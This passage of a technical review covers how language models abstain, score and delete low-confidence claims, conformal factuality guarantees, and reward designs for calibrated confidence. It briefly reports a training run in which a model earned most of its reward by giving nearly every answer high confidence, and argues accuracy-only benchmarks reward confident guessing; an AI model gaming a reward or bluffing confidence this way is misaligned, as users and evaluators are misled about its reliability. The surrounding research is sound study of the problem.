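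The prompt doesn't set the confidence level at which a model should answer. The net score adds one point for a right answer and subtracts one for a wrong answer, so answering raises the expected score whenever the chance of being right is above 50%, but the prompt doesn't mention this rule. A model that answers only when its confidence is at least 90% will have a lower hallucination rate than one that uses the 50% threshold, even if both are equally good at ranking their answers by how likely they are to be right.

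A low hallucination rate also doesn't guarantee that the answers given are accurate. In the 2025 results, Claude 4.5 Haiku had a hallucination rate of 26% and an accuracy of 16%, while GPT-5 had a hallucination rate of 81% and an accuracy of 39%. This implies that about 42% of Haiku's answers were right, compared with 44% of GPT-5's. Haiku avoided many errors by answering less than half as often. Grok 4 is a fairer comparison with GPT-5, because both answered 39% of the questions correctly. Grok's hallucination rate of 64% means it answered about 39% of the questions wrongly, compared with 49% for GPT-5, so it did better whatever the penalty for an error.

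Abstention can also change quickly between releases. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported that Google's Gemini 3 Pro led the test in November 2025 with an accuracy of 53% and a hallucination rate of 88%. Within a year, Gemini 4 Carbon had a hallucination rate of 11%. At OpenAI, the rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose by four points, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). Astra therefore didn't reduce wrong answers simply by giving up right ones.

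Comparisons across these dates are approximate because Artificial Analysis (2026) changed its questions in October 2026, removing those that had become too easy or were public, adding new ones and correcting others. The rise from 51% for GPT-6 Astra to 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra therefore may not mean that the later model guesses more. Developers' figures can also change. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, reported that OpenAI raised some of Astra's published results and continued to change others after its launch.

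### Whether abstention improves with size

The effect of size can't be tested cleanly among these systems because their parameter counts are secret. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (Max) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis*, for instance, notes that OpenAI hasn't disclosed the model's size. Price and accuracy are poor substitutes for parameter count, since both depend on training methods and how much the model reasons before each answer.

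Jackson and colleagues found that, among open models, accuracy rose clearly with the number of parameters, but larger models didn't consistently have lower hallucination rates. Nvidia's Nemotron Nano 9B V2 had a better net score than some models of similar or larger size. Artificial Analysis reported that MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest hallucination rate, 1%, on an earlier version of the leaderboard. A model must decline nearly every question it can't answer correctly to get a rate that low, and a very small model can do this by declining almost everything.

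*PROOF* (Chetvergov, Solovev and colleagues, 2026) gave 18 open models 16,637 multiple-choice questions that included an "I don't know" option. Qwen2.5-7B chose that option so often that its accuracy was 6.6%, below the 8.6% expected from random guessing. Its average token probability for the chosen option was 98%. That figure mostly reflects confidence in the choice to abstain, so it does not show that the model was extremely overconfident in factual claims.

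The same study tested whether models reject every listed answer when none is correct. Every question included a "No correct option" choice, which was the right one in 1,849 additional questions from which the researchers had removed the true answer. On ordinary questions, Ministral 3 14B had the second-highest accuracy, at 52%, and the smallest gap between average confidence and accuracy, at 2.3 points. Despite this good calibration, it chose a false answer 96% of the time when the true one had been removed.

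## Deleting low-confidence claims from long answers

A biography or report may contain dozens of claims, so declining to answer because of a few errors also discards many true claims. Deleting only the low-confidence claims keeps more of the text. A system can set its confidence threshold so that a chosen share of answers contains no false claims. This guarantee holds only for questions like those used to set the threshold, and meeting it may require deleting much of what the reader wanted.

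### From an answer to a list of scored claims

The usual procedure has four steps:

1. A language model splits the answer into claims that each state one fact.
2. A scorer gives each claim a confidence score.
3. Software deletes the claims that score below a threshold.
4. A language model rewrites the remaining claims as continuous text.

Splitting an answer into individual claims matters because one sentence often mixes true and false claims. In the biographies that Min and colleagues collected in 2023, ChatGPT's sentences contained 4.4 facts on average, and 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts. Deleting whole sentences would have removed many true claims along with the false ones.

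Their measure, FActScore, is the share of an answer's facts that a chosen source supports. For an answer $y$ with the set of facts $A_y$,

$$f(y)=\frac{1}{|A_y|}\sum_{a\in A_y}\mathbb{1}[a\text{ is supported}]$$

A model's FActScore is the average of $f(y)$ over the questions it answers. ChatGPT scored 58% in 2023, but its accuracy ranged from 80% for the most widely mentioned people to 16% for the most obscure. Claims near the end of a biography were also less accurate than those near the beginning.

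Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*, compared ways of scoring claims by agreement between sampled answers. The simplest takes $m$ other answers to the same prompt and averages the probability $p_e$, estimated by a separate model, that each answer $y_j$ entails the claim $s$:

$$c(s)=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}p_e(y_j,s)$$

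If four of five other biographies clearly give the same birthplace and the fifth doesn't mention one, the score is about 0.8. More complex methods match each claim with its closest counterpart in every sampled answer, build a network linking claims to answers, or turn each claim into a question, as Farquhar and colleagues did for semantic entropy. The simple method performed as well as these or better, and scoring claims generally worked better than scoring sentences. However, a true but minor detail gets a low score if most other answers leave it out.

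*Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations* (2024) tested seven models and found that those that looked well calibrated for whole answers were poorly calibrated for single claims. For example, a model might give half its claims a confidence of 0.9 and the other half 0.5, when 70% of each half are true. Its average confidence would match its accuracy, but its confidence in each half would be off by 20 percentage points. Rescaling the claim scores can reduce such errors, but it usually doesn't change the order in which claims are deleted.

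Abbasli, Wang and Toyoda (2026), in *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models*, report that claim scores failed on TruthfulQA, the test built around misconceptions, and attribute this to GPT-4o's confidence in false claims. Their figures don't fit that explanation. The area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) was 0.002 and the AUROC was below chance, which is possible only if graders marked nearly everything correct. The expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.412 must therefore come mostly from confidence that was too low.

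### Accurate claims and error-free answers

Even when most claims are true, many answers can contain a false one. If an answer has ten claims, each with an independent 95% chance of being true, the chance that all ten are true is $0.95^{10}$, or about 60%. With 35 claims, ChatGPT's average in Min and colleagues' study, the chance is about 17%.

Real errors within an answer aren't independent, though. If answers contain ten claims each and 95% of all claims are correct, the share of error-free answers could range from 50%, if no answer has more than one error, to 95%, if the errors fill a few answers completely. The accuracy of single claims is therefore a poor guide to how many answers are error-free, and a system that aims for error-free answers has to set its threshold using whole answers.

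### Conformal factuality

In *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, Mohri and Hashimoto (2024) showed how to do this with a small set of calibration answers in which people have labelled every claim. For each answer, they first find the lowest threshold that would remove all its false claims.

Suppose an answer has five claims with scores of 0.9 (true), 0.8 (true), 0.6 (false), 0.5 (true) and 0.3 (false). Removing both false claims requires a threshold just above 0.6, which also removes the true claim at 0.5. The required threshold depends only on the highest-scoring false claim, so one false claim with a high score can force the deletion of most of the answer.

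The method then sorts the required thresholds of all $n$ calibration answers from smallest to largest. To allow a share $\alpha$ of answers to contain an error, it uses the threshold in position

$$k=\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$$

With 50 calibration answers and a 20% error target, $51\times 0.8=40.8$, which rounds up to 41. The system therefore uses the 41st smallest threshold on every new answer.

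The guarantee follows from a symmetry argument. Assume that the calibration answers and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that every order in which they might have arrived is equally likely. The new answer's required threshold is then equally likely to take any of the 51 positions in the combined ranking. It falls in the first 41 with probability 41/51, or 80.4%, and in those cases the system's threshold is high enough to remove every false claim. If no two required thresholds are equal, the general result is

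$$1-\alpha\;\le\;P(\text{no false claim remains})\;\le\;1-\alpha+\frac{1}{n+1}$$

The lower limit doesn't require calibrated scores. It would hold even with random scores, but the system would then have to delete far more true claims to remove the false ones. How much of the answer remains depends on discrimination, which is how well the scores separate true claims from false ones.

Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on GPT-4's answers to 50 prompts from each of three datasets. They labelled the claims themselves after finding many errors in earlier labels by crowd-workers. Their best scoring method counted how many of five more sampled answers contained each claim, and used GPT-4's stated confidence to break ties.

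| Questions | Error-free answers before | Error-free answers after | Claims removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore biographies | 30% | 80% | about half |
| Natural Questions | 78% | 93% | about a quarter |
| MATH (competition problems) | 75% | 95% | about a tenth for the first 15 points |

Biographies lost the most because most of them contained at least one error. Most biographies lost around half their claims, so the method wasn't simply deleting every claim from the difficult ones. With 50 answers per dataset, each percentage has a standard error of several percentage points.

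The guarantee is also an average over possible calibration sets, so a particular conformal threshold can be too low if the calibration answers happen to be easy. The finite-sample bound that Shen used instead holds with a stated confidence for the particular threshold chosen. Mohri and Hashimoto repeatedly split each dataset into calibration and test halves, and the share of error-free answers had a standard deviation of about nine points across splits. With 50 calibration answers and a 20% target, the theoretical standard deviation of the true rate is about 5.5 points.

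Small calibration sets also limit how strict the target can be. With a 1% error target and 50 answers, the formula gives the 51st smallest threshold, but there are only 50, so the only safe choice is to delete everything. A 1% target requires at least 99 answers.

### Changes in questions, models and settings

Exchangeability fails if users start asking about different subjects, and it can also fail if the questions stay the same but the model changes. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-Based LLMs Robust?*, tested the method and its exchangeability assumption on retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) systems, in which the model receives reference documents along with the question.

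The researchers set thresholds using Mohri and Hashimoto's labelled GPT-4 answers and applied them to answers from Qwen3-4B. The share of error-free answers could fall below the target, especially when the target was high, and the drop was large on mathematics. Some scorers still met the target, but only by deleting many more true claims. The scorers that had seemed robust behaved differently when the researchers switched to a small Llama or SmolLM2 model.

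A harsher test replaced 10%, 25% or 50% of the true claims in the test answers with plausible false ones. The share of error-free answers fell sharply as this proportion rose. Adding enough false claims to the calibration answers too restored the share to the target but left many more answers with no claims. The scorers gave the planted claims scores similar to those of true ones, so only a much higher threshold could remove them.

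*Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) examined smaller changes, keeping the questions the same but varying the sampling temperature and the precision of the model's stored parameters. Across eight small models and four datasets, tests that used the same settings for calibration and deployment substantially overstated how reliable the system would be after those settings changed.

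The average can hide large differences between topics. If users ask about famous and obscure people equally often, an 80% rate could mean 95% for answers about famous people and 65% for answers about obscure ones. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) describes a 2024 extension by Cherian and colleagues that gives guarantees for separate groups of prompts. These guarantees require enough labelled answers from each group.

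### Claims that depend on deleted ones

Deleting a claim can leave a later one without support, most obviously in mathematics, where each step relies on earlier steps. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (Rubin-Toles, Gambhir and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a problem about points on a line. Ordinary filtering removed the false steps but also deleted a true equation that the next step used, so the remaining text was correct but hard to follow.

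This method requires each remaining claim to follow from the question, accepted knowledge and the claims before it. GPT-4o first draws a graph of which claims depend on which. At each possible threshold, software deletes the claims that score too low, then any claim that depends on a deleted one. The calibration works as before, except that the threshold is chosen so that the remaining claims are both true and supported.

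On MATH problems, about 90% of the filtered answers met this stricter standard while keeping close to 80% of their claims. They were also a better starting point for another attempt. GPT's error rate was originally 28%. It fell to 10% when the researchers gave the model its filtered answer and asked it to fill in the gaps, compared with 26% after ordinary filtering at the same 5% error target.

An error-free answer could still be incomplete and of little help to someone who wanted the solution. At a 10% error target, only 64% of the error-free answers contained the correct final answer, the same rate as with ordinary filtering.

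The method didn't work on biographies, where the graphs made no sense and contained loops. Biographical facts usually don't depend on each other, but Min and colleagues' annotators found some that became irrelevant because they depended on an earlier unsupported one. If a system deletes a false claim that someone won a prize but keeps a sentence about the ceremony, the reader may infer the false claim anyway.

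In the last step, a model rewrites the remaining claims as fluent text. Mohri and Hashimoto's guarantee for the finished text assumes that this model neither adds nor removes claims, but *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) points out that it may introduce new false ones. The paper proposes calibrating how the language model samples complete answers, so that no filtered answer has to be rewritten.

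### Empty answers and trivial claims

An answer with no claims contains no false claims, so it counts as a success under the usual measures. Chen and colleagues therefore also reported the share of answers that kept at least one claim, and the share of those answers that had no errors. At high targets, many answers in their tests were empty or contained too little to be useful, even though the models had received documents with the information they needed.

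Trivial claims can also inflate accuracy. FActScore gives every fact equal weight, so "she was a person" counts as much as a date of birth. If seven of ten claims are true, adding ten obviously true claims raises accuracy from 70% to 85%, even though the reader learns nothing new.

One response is to combine accuracy with a measure of completeness. Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Only Say What You Know*, use a score based on the number of supported claims $S$ among the answer's $N$ claims, and the number $K$ that a good answer would be expected to contain:

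$$P=\frac{S}{N},\qquad R=\min\!\left(\frac{S}{K},1\right),\qquad F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

The ten-claim biography from the beginning has seven true claims, so its $F_1$ is 0.70 when $K=10$. Deleting two false claims and one true one raises accuracy to 86%, but $F_1$ only to 0.71. Keeping only three claims, all true, gives perfect accuracy but an $F_1$ of 0.46. The score penalizes short answers but not padding, because trivial claims also count toward $S$.

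A measure of information deals with padding more directly. *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026) measures how far a claim narrows down the possibilities. If $E$ is the set of all people and $E_c$ is the set of people for whom claim $c$ would be true, its information is

$$I(c)=1-\frac{\ln|E_c|}{\ln|E|}$$

The database Wikidata listed about 12.4 million people, of whom 20,313 were born in London and 135,340 in England. "Born in London" therefore scores 0.39, "born in England" 0.28 and "is a person" 0. These scores depend on which people Wikidata includes, and a precise fact isn't necessarily the one a reader needs.

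### Making a claim vaguer instead of deleting it

A model may have low confidence in the day someone was born but high confidence in the year. Deleting the whole claim loses the year too, while a vaguer claim that gives only the year keeps it.

In *Answer Only as Precisely as Justified*, Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches on GPT-5.4's answers to all 2,280 prompts in LongFact, a set of questions that call for long factual answers. Their system keeps a claim if its score is high enough. Otherwise it tries a vaguer version, and deletes the claim if that also scores too low. In the last column, a claim kept in its original form counts as 1 and a vaguer version as 0.6, whether or not the claim is true.

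| Method | Claims kept | Retained accuracy | Detail kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 11,705 | 92.3% | 100% |
| Withholding whole answers | 7,365 | 98.3% | 62.9% |
| Deleting claims | 10,823 | 98.8% | 92.5% |
| Deleting claims or making them vaguer | 11,085 | 98.7% | 93.8% |

Withholding whole answers removed more than a third of the claims and gave lower accuracy than deleting only the low-confidence ones. Based on the figures, about 770 of the 882 deleted claims were false, so deletion removed only about 1% of the true claims.

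Vaguer claims added little here. Judging by the counts, the two claim-level methods differed by about 260 vaguer claims, roughly 94% of which were supported. These claims are worth having, but they amount to only 2% of the original text and slightly lowered overall accuracy.

The scorer compared each claim with the available evidence, and the labels also recorded whether that evidence supported the claim. Detecting errors without evidence is harder, so these results don't show that GPT-5.4's own confidence is as good at detecting them.

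Goren and colleagues tested that harder case using the confidence each model stated for its own claims, which gave a better trade-off in their comparison than token probabilities or P(True). For each doubtful claim, the model wrote a series of increasingly vague versions and scored them. The system then kept the most specific version that scored above the threshold.

The table shows AURC multiplied by 100, where lower is better. Coverage here is the share of information kept, and each pair of values is calculated only over the coverage range that both methods reached.

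| Model | Biographies, deletion | Biographies, vaguer claims | LongFact, deletion | LongFact, vaguer claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 71.0 | 59.0 | 32.4 | 27.9 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 60.4 | 44.6 | 36.4 | 29.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 45.9 | 41.1 | 30.3 | 27.3 |
| Qwen3-30B | 47.0 | 40.3 | 15.8 | 14.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 11.6 | 7.5 | 14.0 | 12.5 |

Making low-confidence claims vaguer worked better than deleting them for every model on both datasets, by an average of 21% on biographies and 13% on LongFact. The advantage was larger than in Huang and colleagues' study, probably because these models made more errors, so more claims could be saved by rewording.

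Even so, a weak model may have to become very vague. In gpt-oss-20b's biography of the film director George Cukor, 70% of the claims were unsupported. A threshold of 98% reduced this to 17% but kept only 18% of the information. The edited biography placed Cukor's birth in the 1890s and described him as an older adult at the end of his life. A reader would learn little from it, but in the researchers' tests, both people and language models generally preferred the edited answers to the originals.

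### Training models to score their own claims

Instead of adding a scorer afterwards, developers can train a model to list its claims with a confidence for each. Liu and Wang (2026), in *Think Through Uncertainty*, do this in a method called CURE. They first teach the format, then train the model to prefer versions of its answers with corrected confidences, and finally reward it for true claims. The reward for an answer with correctness labels $z_k$ (1 for true, 0 for false) is

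$$r=\sum_k (z_k-0.6)$$

A claim with probability $p$ of being true adds $p-0.6$ to the expected reward, so including it raises the expected reward only when $p$ is above 0.6. This resembles Chow's rule, but the model applies it while writing. A separate confidence threshold can then delete more claims from the finished list.

The table compares CURE with L2RF, a method that rewards factual answers without training confidence. Both start from Llama 3.1 8B, and the fourth column shows that model's AUROC before training.

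| Test | Accuracy, L2RF | Accuracy, CURE | AUROC, original model | AUROC, CURE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FactBench | 77.1% | 84.4% | 0.541 | 0.667 |
| LongFact | 79.4% | 90.2% | 0.591 | 0.669 |
| Biographies | 47.1% | 65.9% | 0.691 | 0.676 |

CURE improved accuracy much more consistently than discrimination. With an AUROC of only about 0.67, thresholds will still delete many true claims. On biographies, AUROC fell slightly and ECE worsened from 0.124 to 0.189. CURE was still better for deletion, because the original model's accuracy was only 45.7%. AUGRC, the average share of all claims that are false and kept, fell from 0.224 to 0.131. The AUROC comparison is only approximate, since the original model's scores came from token probabilities and CURE's are stated confidences.

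The order of training mattered. When Liu and Wang rewarded accuracy and calibration together, about 95% of the model's confidence scores rose above 0.9. As the model made fewer mistakes, it could easily earn most of the reward by giving every answer high confidence. CURE avoids this by leaving the confidence scores out of the last stage of training.

Luo, Peng and colleagues apply a similar idea to reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering. They label each step reliable or unreliable by checking its claims against search results, then train the model to produce these labels itself and base its answer on the reliable steps. This raised the average $F_1$ of Qwen3-8B on five tests from 65.6 to 69.1. A method that taught the model to decline whole questions lowered the average to 30.2, because a declined question contributes no supported claims.

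### Scoring models of different sizes

Chen and colleagues made the most direct comparison of scoring models by size. They had gpt-5-nano write biographies from Wikipedia pages, then had models of different sizes score the same claims from those biographies.

With a target of 90% error-free answers, among Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, the larger ones kept more of the true claims. SmolLM2 models showed no consistent benefit from size between 135 million and 1.7 billion parameters. In the Qwen3 family (0.6 to 32 billion), larger models did worse. A 184-million-parameter model trained to judge whether a document supports a statement matched or beat the general language models.

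The scorers had access to the Wikipedia page, so this experiment tested how well they could check a claim against a text. It doesn't show whether a larger model is better at recognizing false claims in its own unaided writing.

Goren and colleagues' results are more relevant to that question but just as mixed. After deletion, gpt-oss-120b had a lower AURC than gpt-oss-20b on biographies but a higher one on LongFact. Qwen3-30B was far better than Qwen3-4B on LongFact and slightly worse on biographies. AURC also depends on how accurate each model was before deletion, and the range of coverage may differ between models. The two gpt-oss models are also closer in size than their names suggest, because they use only 5.1 billion and 3.6 billion parameters for each token.

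Luo, Peng and colleagues found a more regular pattern among Qwen3 models. Training the models to label their own steps raised average $F_1$ by 2.6 points for the 4B model, 3.5 for the 8B and 5.6 for the 14B. These gains fit their observation that smaller models often struggle to estimate reliability. But Llama 3.1 8B gained 10.3 points, so the starting model mattered at least as much as size. $F_1$ also combines accuracy with completeness, so it doesn't isolate how well the labels separate true steps from false ones.

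There is therefore little evidence that larger models are better at choosing which claims to delete from their own long answers. In a cleaner test, models of several sizes from one family would each score their own claims and a shared set, without reference documents, and the results would include AUROC and full rejection curves.

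## How later training weakens or restores the signal

Comparing models of different sizes can't isolate what training does to confidence, because the models also differ in accuracy and often in training. To hold size fixed, researchers train copies of one model with different rewards and compare the resulting confidence scores. In earlier work, preference training left a Mistral model overconfident when supervised training had not, although adjusting a single temperature setting largely corrected the confidence of Anthropic's preference-trained models. Newer experiments train the confidence scores directly, and some give small models a better confidence signal than much larger systems have.

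### Why a reward for correct answers encourages guessing

Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model whose best answer has probability $p$ of being right scores $p$ points on average by answering and zero by abstaining, so guessing never lowers its expected score. Even a random guess at someone's birthday earns 1/365 of a point on average.

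Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that confident falsehoods survive later training because developers choose between models using tests that seldom reward abstaining. The falsehoods originate in pretraining, because some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, their theory predicts that a calibrated base model of any size will get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Later training could teach the model to abstain on such questions, but nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined gave no credit for abstaining.

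A reward for correct answers also doesn't depend on stated confidence, so a model gets the same reward for an answer whether it states 99% or 40% confidence. When Luo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with this kind of reward, its mean confidence was 1.00 on right answers and 0.98 on wrong ones.

The effect on ranking is less consistent. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) rewarded Qwen3-8B for correct answers to mathematics problems. The model's average AUROC rose from 0.719 to 0.732 on mathematics and fell from 0.657 to 0.642 on other tasks. Training for accuracy alone seems mostly to leave the confidence signal untrained rather than destroy it.

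### A score that makes abstaining worthwhile

Kalai and colleagues propose a score with a confidence threshold $t$. A right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0, and a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$ points. The expected score from answering is

$$p-(1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}=\frac{p(1-t)-(1-p)\,t}{1-t}=\frac{p-t}{1-t}$$

The expected score from answering is positive exactly when the model's chance of being right, $p$, exceeds the threshold, $t$, so the model should answer only then. The penalty for a wrong answer is 1 point at a threshold of 0.5, 3 points at 0.75 (the 2025 paper misprints this as 2) and 9 points at 0.9. A threshold of 0 gives the ordinary test, which doesn't penalize wrong answers.

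The arithmetic is essentially Chow's rule from 1970, with $t$ equal to one minus his penalty for rejection. Kalai and colleagues mainly add the proposal to state the penalty for wrong answers in the question, and to do this in benchmarks that developers already compete on. One model can then do best at every threshold by adjusting how often it abstains. Without a stated penalty, whether a cautious model outscores a bold one can depend on which penalty the grader chooses.

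Current models don't follow the rule well even when it is stated. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a later version of the work, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) gave the SimpleQA questions and the scoring rule to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. The models abstained more as the threshold rose. At thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9, however, the share of right answers among those given was below the threshold for all four models, so their scores were negative and they would have done better by declining every question.

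The same experiment shows how ranking models by accuracy can discourage a useful safeguard. The researchers had each model answer twice and abstain if its two answers disagreed. When the prompt left out the scoring rule, this lowered Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy over all questions from 71% to 61%. But its reported scores imply that wrong answers fell from 28% of questions to 9%, which raised accuracy on the questions it answered from about 72% to 87%.

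### Training a 4B model to state its confidence

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, first trained a model directly on the rule of answering only when its confidence meets a stated threshold. They drew a random threshold for each training question, stated it in the prompt and applied the matching penalty for wrong answers. The model learned to abstain more, but it hardly adjusted to the threshold, and it declined questions even at a threshold of 0, where wrong answers carry no penalty. Varying the penalty so much between questions probably made the reward too noisy to learn from.

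Their second approach removes the threshold from the prompt. The model states a confidence $s$ with each answer, and software shows the answer only if $s$ is at least $t$. To keep the reward within bounds, they rescale the three scores to 1 for a right answer, $2t-1$ for abstaining and $-1$ for a wrong answer, which leaves the best choice at each threshold unchanged. They then average over all thresholds from 0 to 1. With $y=1$ for a right answer and $y=0$ for a wrong one, the reward is

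$$R=\int_0^s(2y-1)\,dt+\int_s^1(2t-1)\,dt=2ys-s^2=y-(s-y)^2$$

The result is one point for being right minus the Brier penalty on the stated confidence. If the answer has probability $p$ of being right, the expected reward is

$$\mathbb{E}[R]=p^2-(s-p)^2$$

The model scores highest when its stated confidence $s$ equals its probability of being correct $p$, and its score still rises with $p$, so it has no incentive to give wrong answers that are easy to predict.

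Wu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on mathematics problems and tested it on BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard ones. Their main measure is the ratio of right to wrong answers shown, averaged over all thresholds and compared with the ratio when the model answers everything. They report the logarithm of this improvement. Because an answer with confidence $s$ appears at a share $s$ of the thresholds, the measure simplifies to

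$$\text{gain}=\ln\frac{\text{mean confidence of right answers}}{\text{mean confidence of wrong answers}}$$

The trained model's best-known result is 0.806, compared with 0.207 for GPT-5. This means the trained model's confidence was about 2.2 times as high on right answers as on wrong ones, while GPT-5's was 1.2 times as high.

This measure penalizes overconfidence as well as poor ranking. Scorer B in the first section ranks answers perfectly, but its gain would be only 0.04 because its confidences are 0.99 and 0.95. AUROC is a better guide to rejection, and it is also higher for the trained model. The last column below gives AUGRC, the share of all answers that are wrong and kept, averaged over all coverages. It is calculated from the paper's accuracies and AUROCs with the earlier formula.

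| Model | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Gain | AUGRC (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, original | 29.1% | 0.632 | 0.715 | 0.084 | 0.310 |
| Qwen3-4B, rewarded for accuracy | 36.1% | 0.560 | 0.786 | 0.101 | 0.254 |
| Qwen3-4B, rewarded for confidence in the whole answer | 39.5% | 0.177 | 0.902 | 0.802 | 0.206 |
| Qwen3-4B, rewarded for confidence in each step | 38.5% | 0.166 | 0.883 | 0.806 | 0.217 |
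| o4-mini | 52.7% | 0.164 | 0.738 | 0.515 | 0.177 |
| GPT-5 | 68.0% | 0.160 | 0.706 | 0.207 | 0.115 |

The second and third rows give the cleanest comparison because both models started from the same 4B model and trained on the same problems. Changing the reward raised AUROC from 0.786 to 0.902 without lowering accuracy.

The comparison with GPT-5 is less fair because Wu and colleagues trained the 4B model to give its confidence on this kind of problem but only prompted the commercial models for theirs. GPT-5 might have improved as much with the same training. With 100 problems, the standard errors of these AUROCs are roughly 0.03 to 0.05, too small to explain a gap of about 0.2.

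The model with a gain of 0.806 stated a confidence for each step of its solution. Nobody had labelled the individual steps, so the researchers multiplied the step confidences together and rewarded the product according to whether the final answer was right. This left the step confidences too high, because multiplying even fairly high confidences gives a low product (ten steps at 0.8 each give 0.11). Using the lowest step confidence instead of the product raised the AUROC for individual steps from 0.741 to 0.788, compared with 0.617 for the original model.

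### What the small model could and couldn't do

Wu and colleagues then tested the model trained on whole-answer confidence on SimpleQA, without any training on factual questions.

| Model | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, original | 6.2% | 0.821 | 0.561 |
| Qwen3-4B, rewarded for confidence | 5.8% | 0.459 | 0.704 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54.5% | 0.451 | 0.556 |
| Grok 4 | 49.2% | 0.307 | 0.664 |
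| GPT-5 | 43.8% | 0.098 | 0.838 |

Some of the improvement therefore carried over from mathematics to facts. The paper's abstract says the trained model's calibration error is on par with that of Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. This is fair for Gemini, but it overstates how well the trained model compares with Grok 4. The trained model was still badly overconfident, with an average confidence of around 50% and an accuracy of 5.8%.

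Better confidence ranking couldn't make up for the 4B model's missing knowledge. Even if the model had ranked every right answer above every wrong one, retained accuracy on the top tenth of its answers would have been only 58%. On BeyondAIME, GPT-5 ranked its answers less well than the trained models did, but its AUGRC was about half theirs because it made far fewer errors.

A good confidence signal therefore doesn't require a large model, though answering many questions correctly may. Some limits may even be easier to detect in a small model. Wu and colleagues repeat an example from Kalai and colleagues in which a model with no ability in Māori can decline any question in the language, while a model with some ability has to estimate whether it can answer correctly. But they trained only one size of model, so it's unclear from their experiment whether a larger model would gain more or less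 from the same training.

### Rewarding calibration or rewarding the curve

Wu and colleagues averaged over thresholds and arrived at the same reward that Damani and colleagues had proposed in 2025 as RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards). Luo and colleagues argue that calibration is the wrong target when the purpose is to reject low-confidence claims. They propose RLSR (reinforcement learning for selection reward), which targets AURC instead.

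They argue that calibration is neither necessary nor sufficient for useful rejection. For example, scorer A in the first section was perfectly calibrated but useless for rejection, while scorer B was badly overconfident but ranked perfectly.

The argument is correct about calibration, but it doesn't prove that RLCR has the wrong reward, because the Brier score also rewards discrimination. Models C and D in the earlier Brier-score example were equally accurate and equally well calibrated, but under RLCR's reward D would earn 0.48 points per question and C only 0.36, because D's confidence better separates its right answers from its wrong ones. Experiments are needed to test whether models learn to earn that extra reward in training.

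RLSR pools many answers from a training batch and ranks them by stated confidence. Each answer's reward is the AURC weight for its rank, positive if the answer is right and negative if it is wrong, so the most confident answers receive the largest rewards and penalties. AURC itself only penalizes errors, so without the positive rewards, a right answer given with high confidence would score no higher than one given with low confidence.

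Luo and colleagues trained copies of Qwen2.5-7B on HotPotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, and tested them on versions of those questions and on six unfamiliar question sets.

| Training | AURC, HotPotQA | ECE, HotPotQA | Accuracy at 10% coverage, HotPotQA | AURC, unfamiliar sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.57 | 46.0% | 0.44 |
| Reward for accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 | 45.5% | 0.47 |
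| RLCR | 0.51 | 0.05 | 53.5% | 0.46 |
| RLSR | 0.44 | 0.24 | 66.0% | 0.41 |

RLCR had by far the best calibration, but RLSR had the best rejection curve. To check that differences in accuracy didn't explain this, the researchers compared confidence on questions that all three trained versions got right or all three got wrong. RLCR's mean confidence was 0.45 on the right answers and 0.39 on the wrong ones, compared with 0.89 and 0.52 for RLSR. In this experiment, RLCR had mostly learned to state a confidence near its overall accuracy.

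RLSR's advantage over RLCR was smaller after training on mathematics, with an AURC of 0.24 against 0.26. It disappeared on unfamiliar questions when the researchers trained on HotPotQA with 32 questions per batch instead of 48, which raised RLSR's AURC to 0.47, slightly worse than RLCR's.

Luo and colleagues acknowledge that a good area under the curve doesn't guarantee better coverage at any particular error limit, and that coverage at a strict limit can be very low. For example, they tested the HotPotQA-trained models on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, with a target of 75% accuracy. All the models were 57% to 59% accurate without rejection. RLSR reached 78.9% by answering only 3.0% of the questions. RLCR answered 1.4% and missed the target, with 72.2%.

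Those percentages correspond to 30 of 38 answers right for RLSR and 13 of 18 for RLCR, which are too few answers to show which method is better. By the Clopper–Pearson bound, eight errors in 38 answers are compatible with a true error rate of about 35%, so the test also can't show that RLSR would keep meeting the 75% target.

### Why confidence stays bunched

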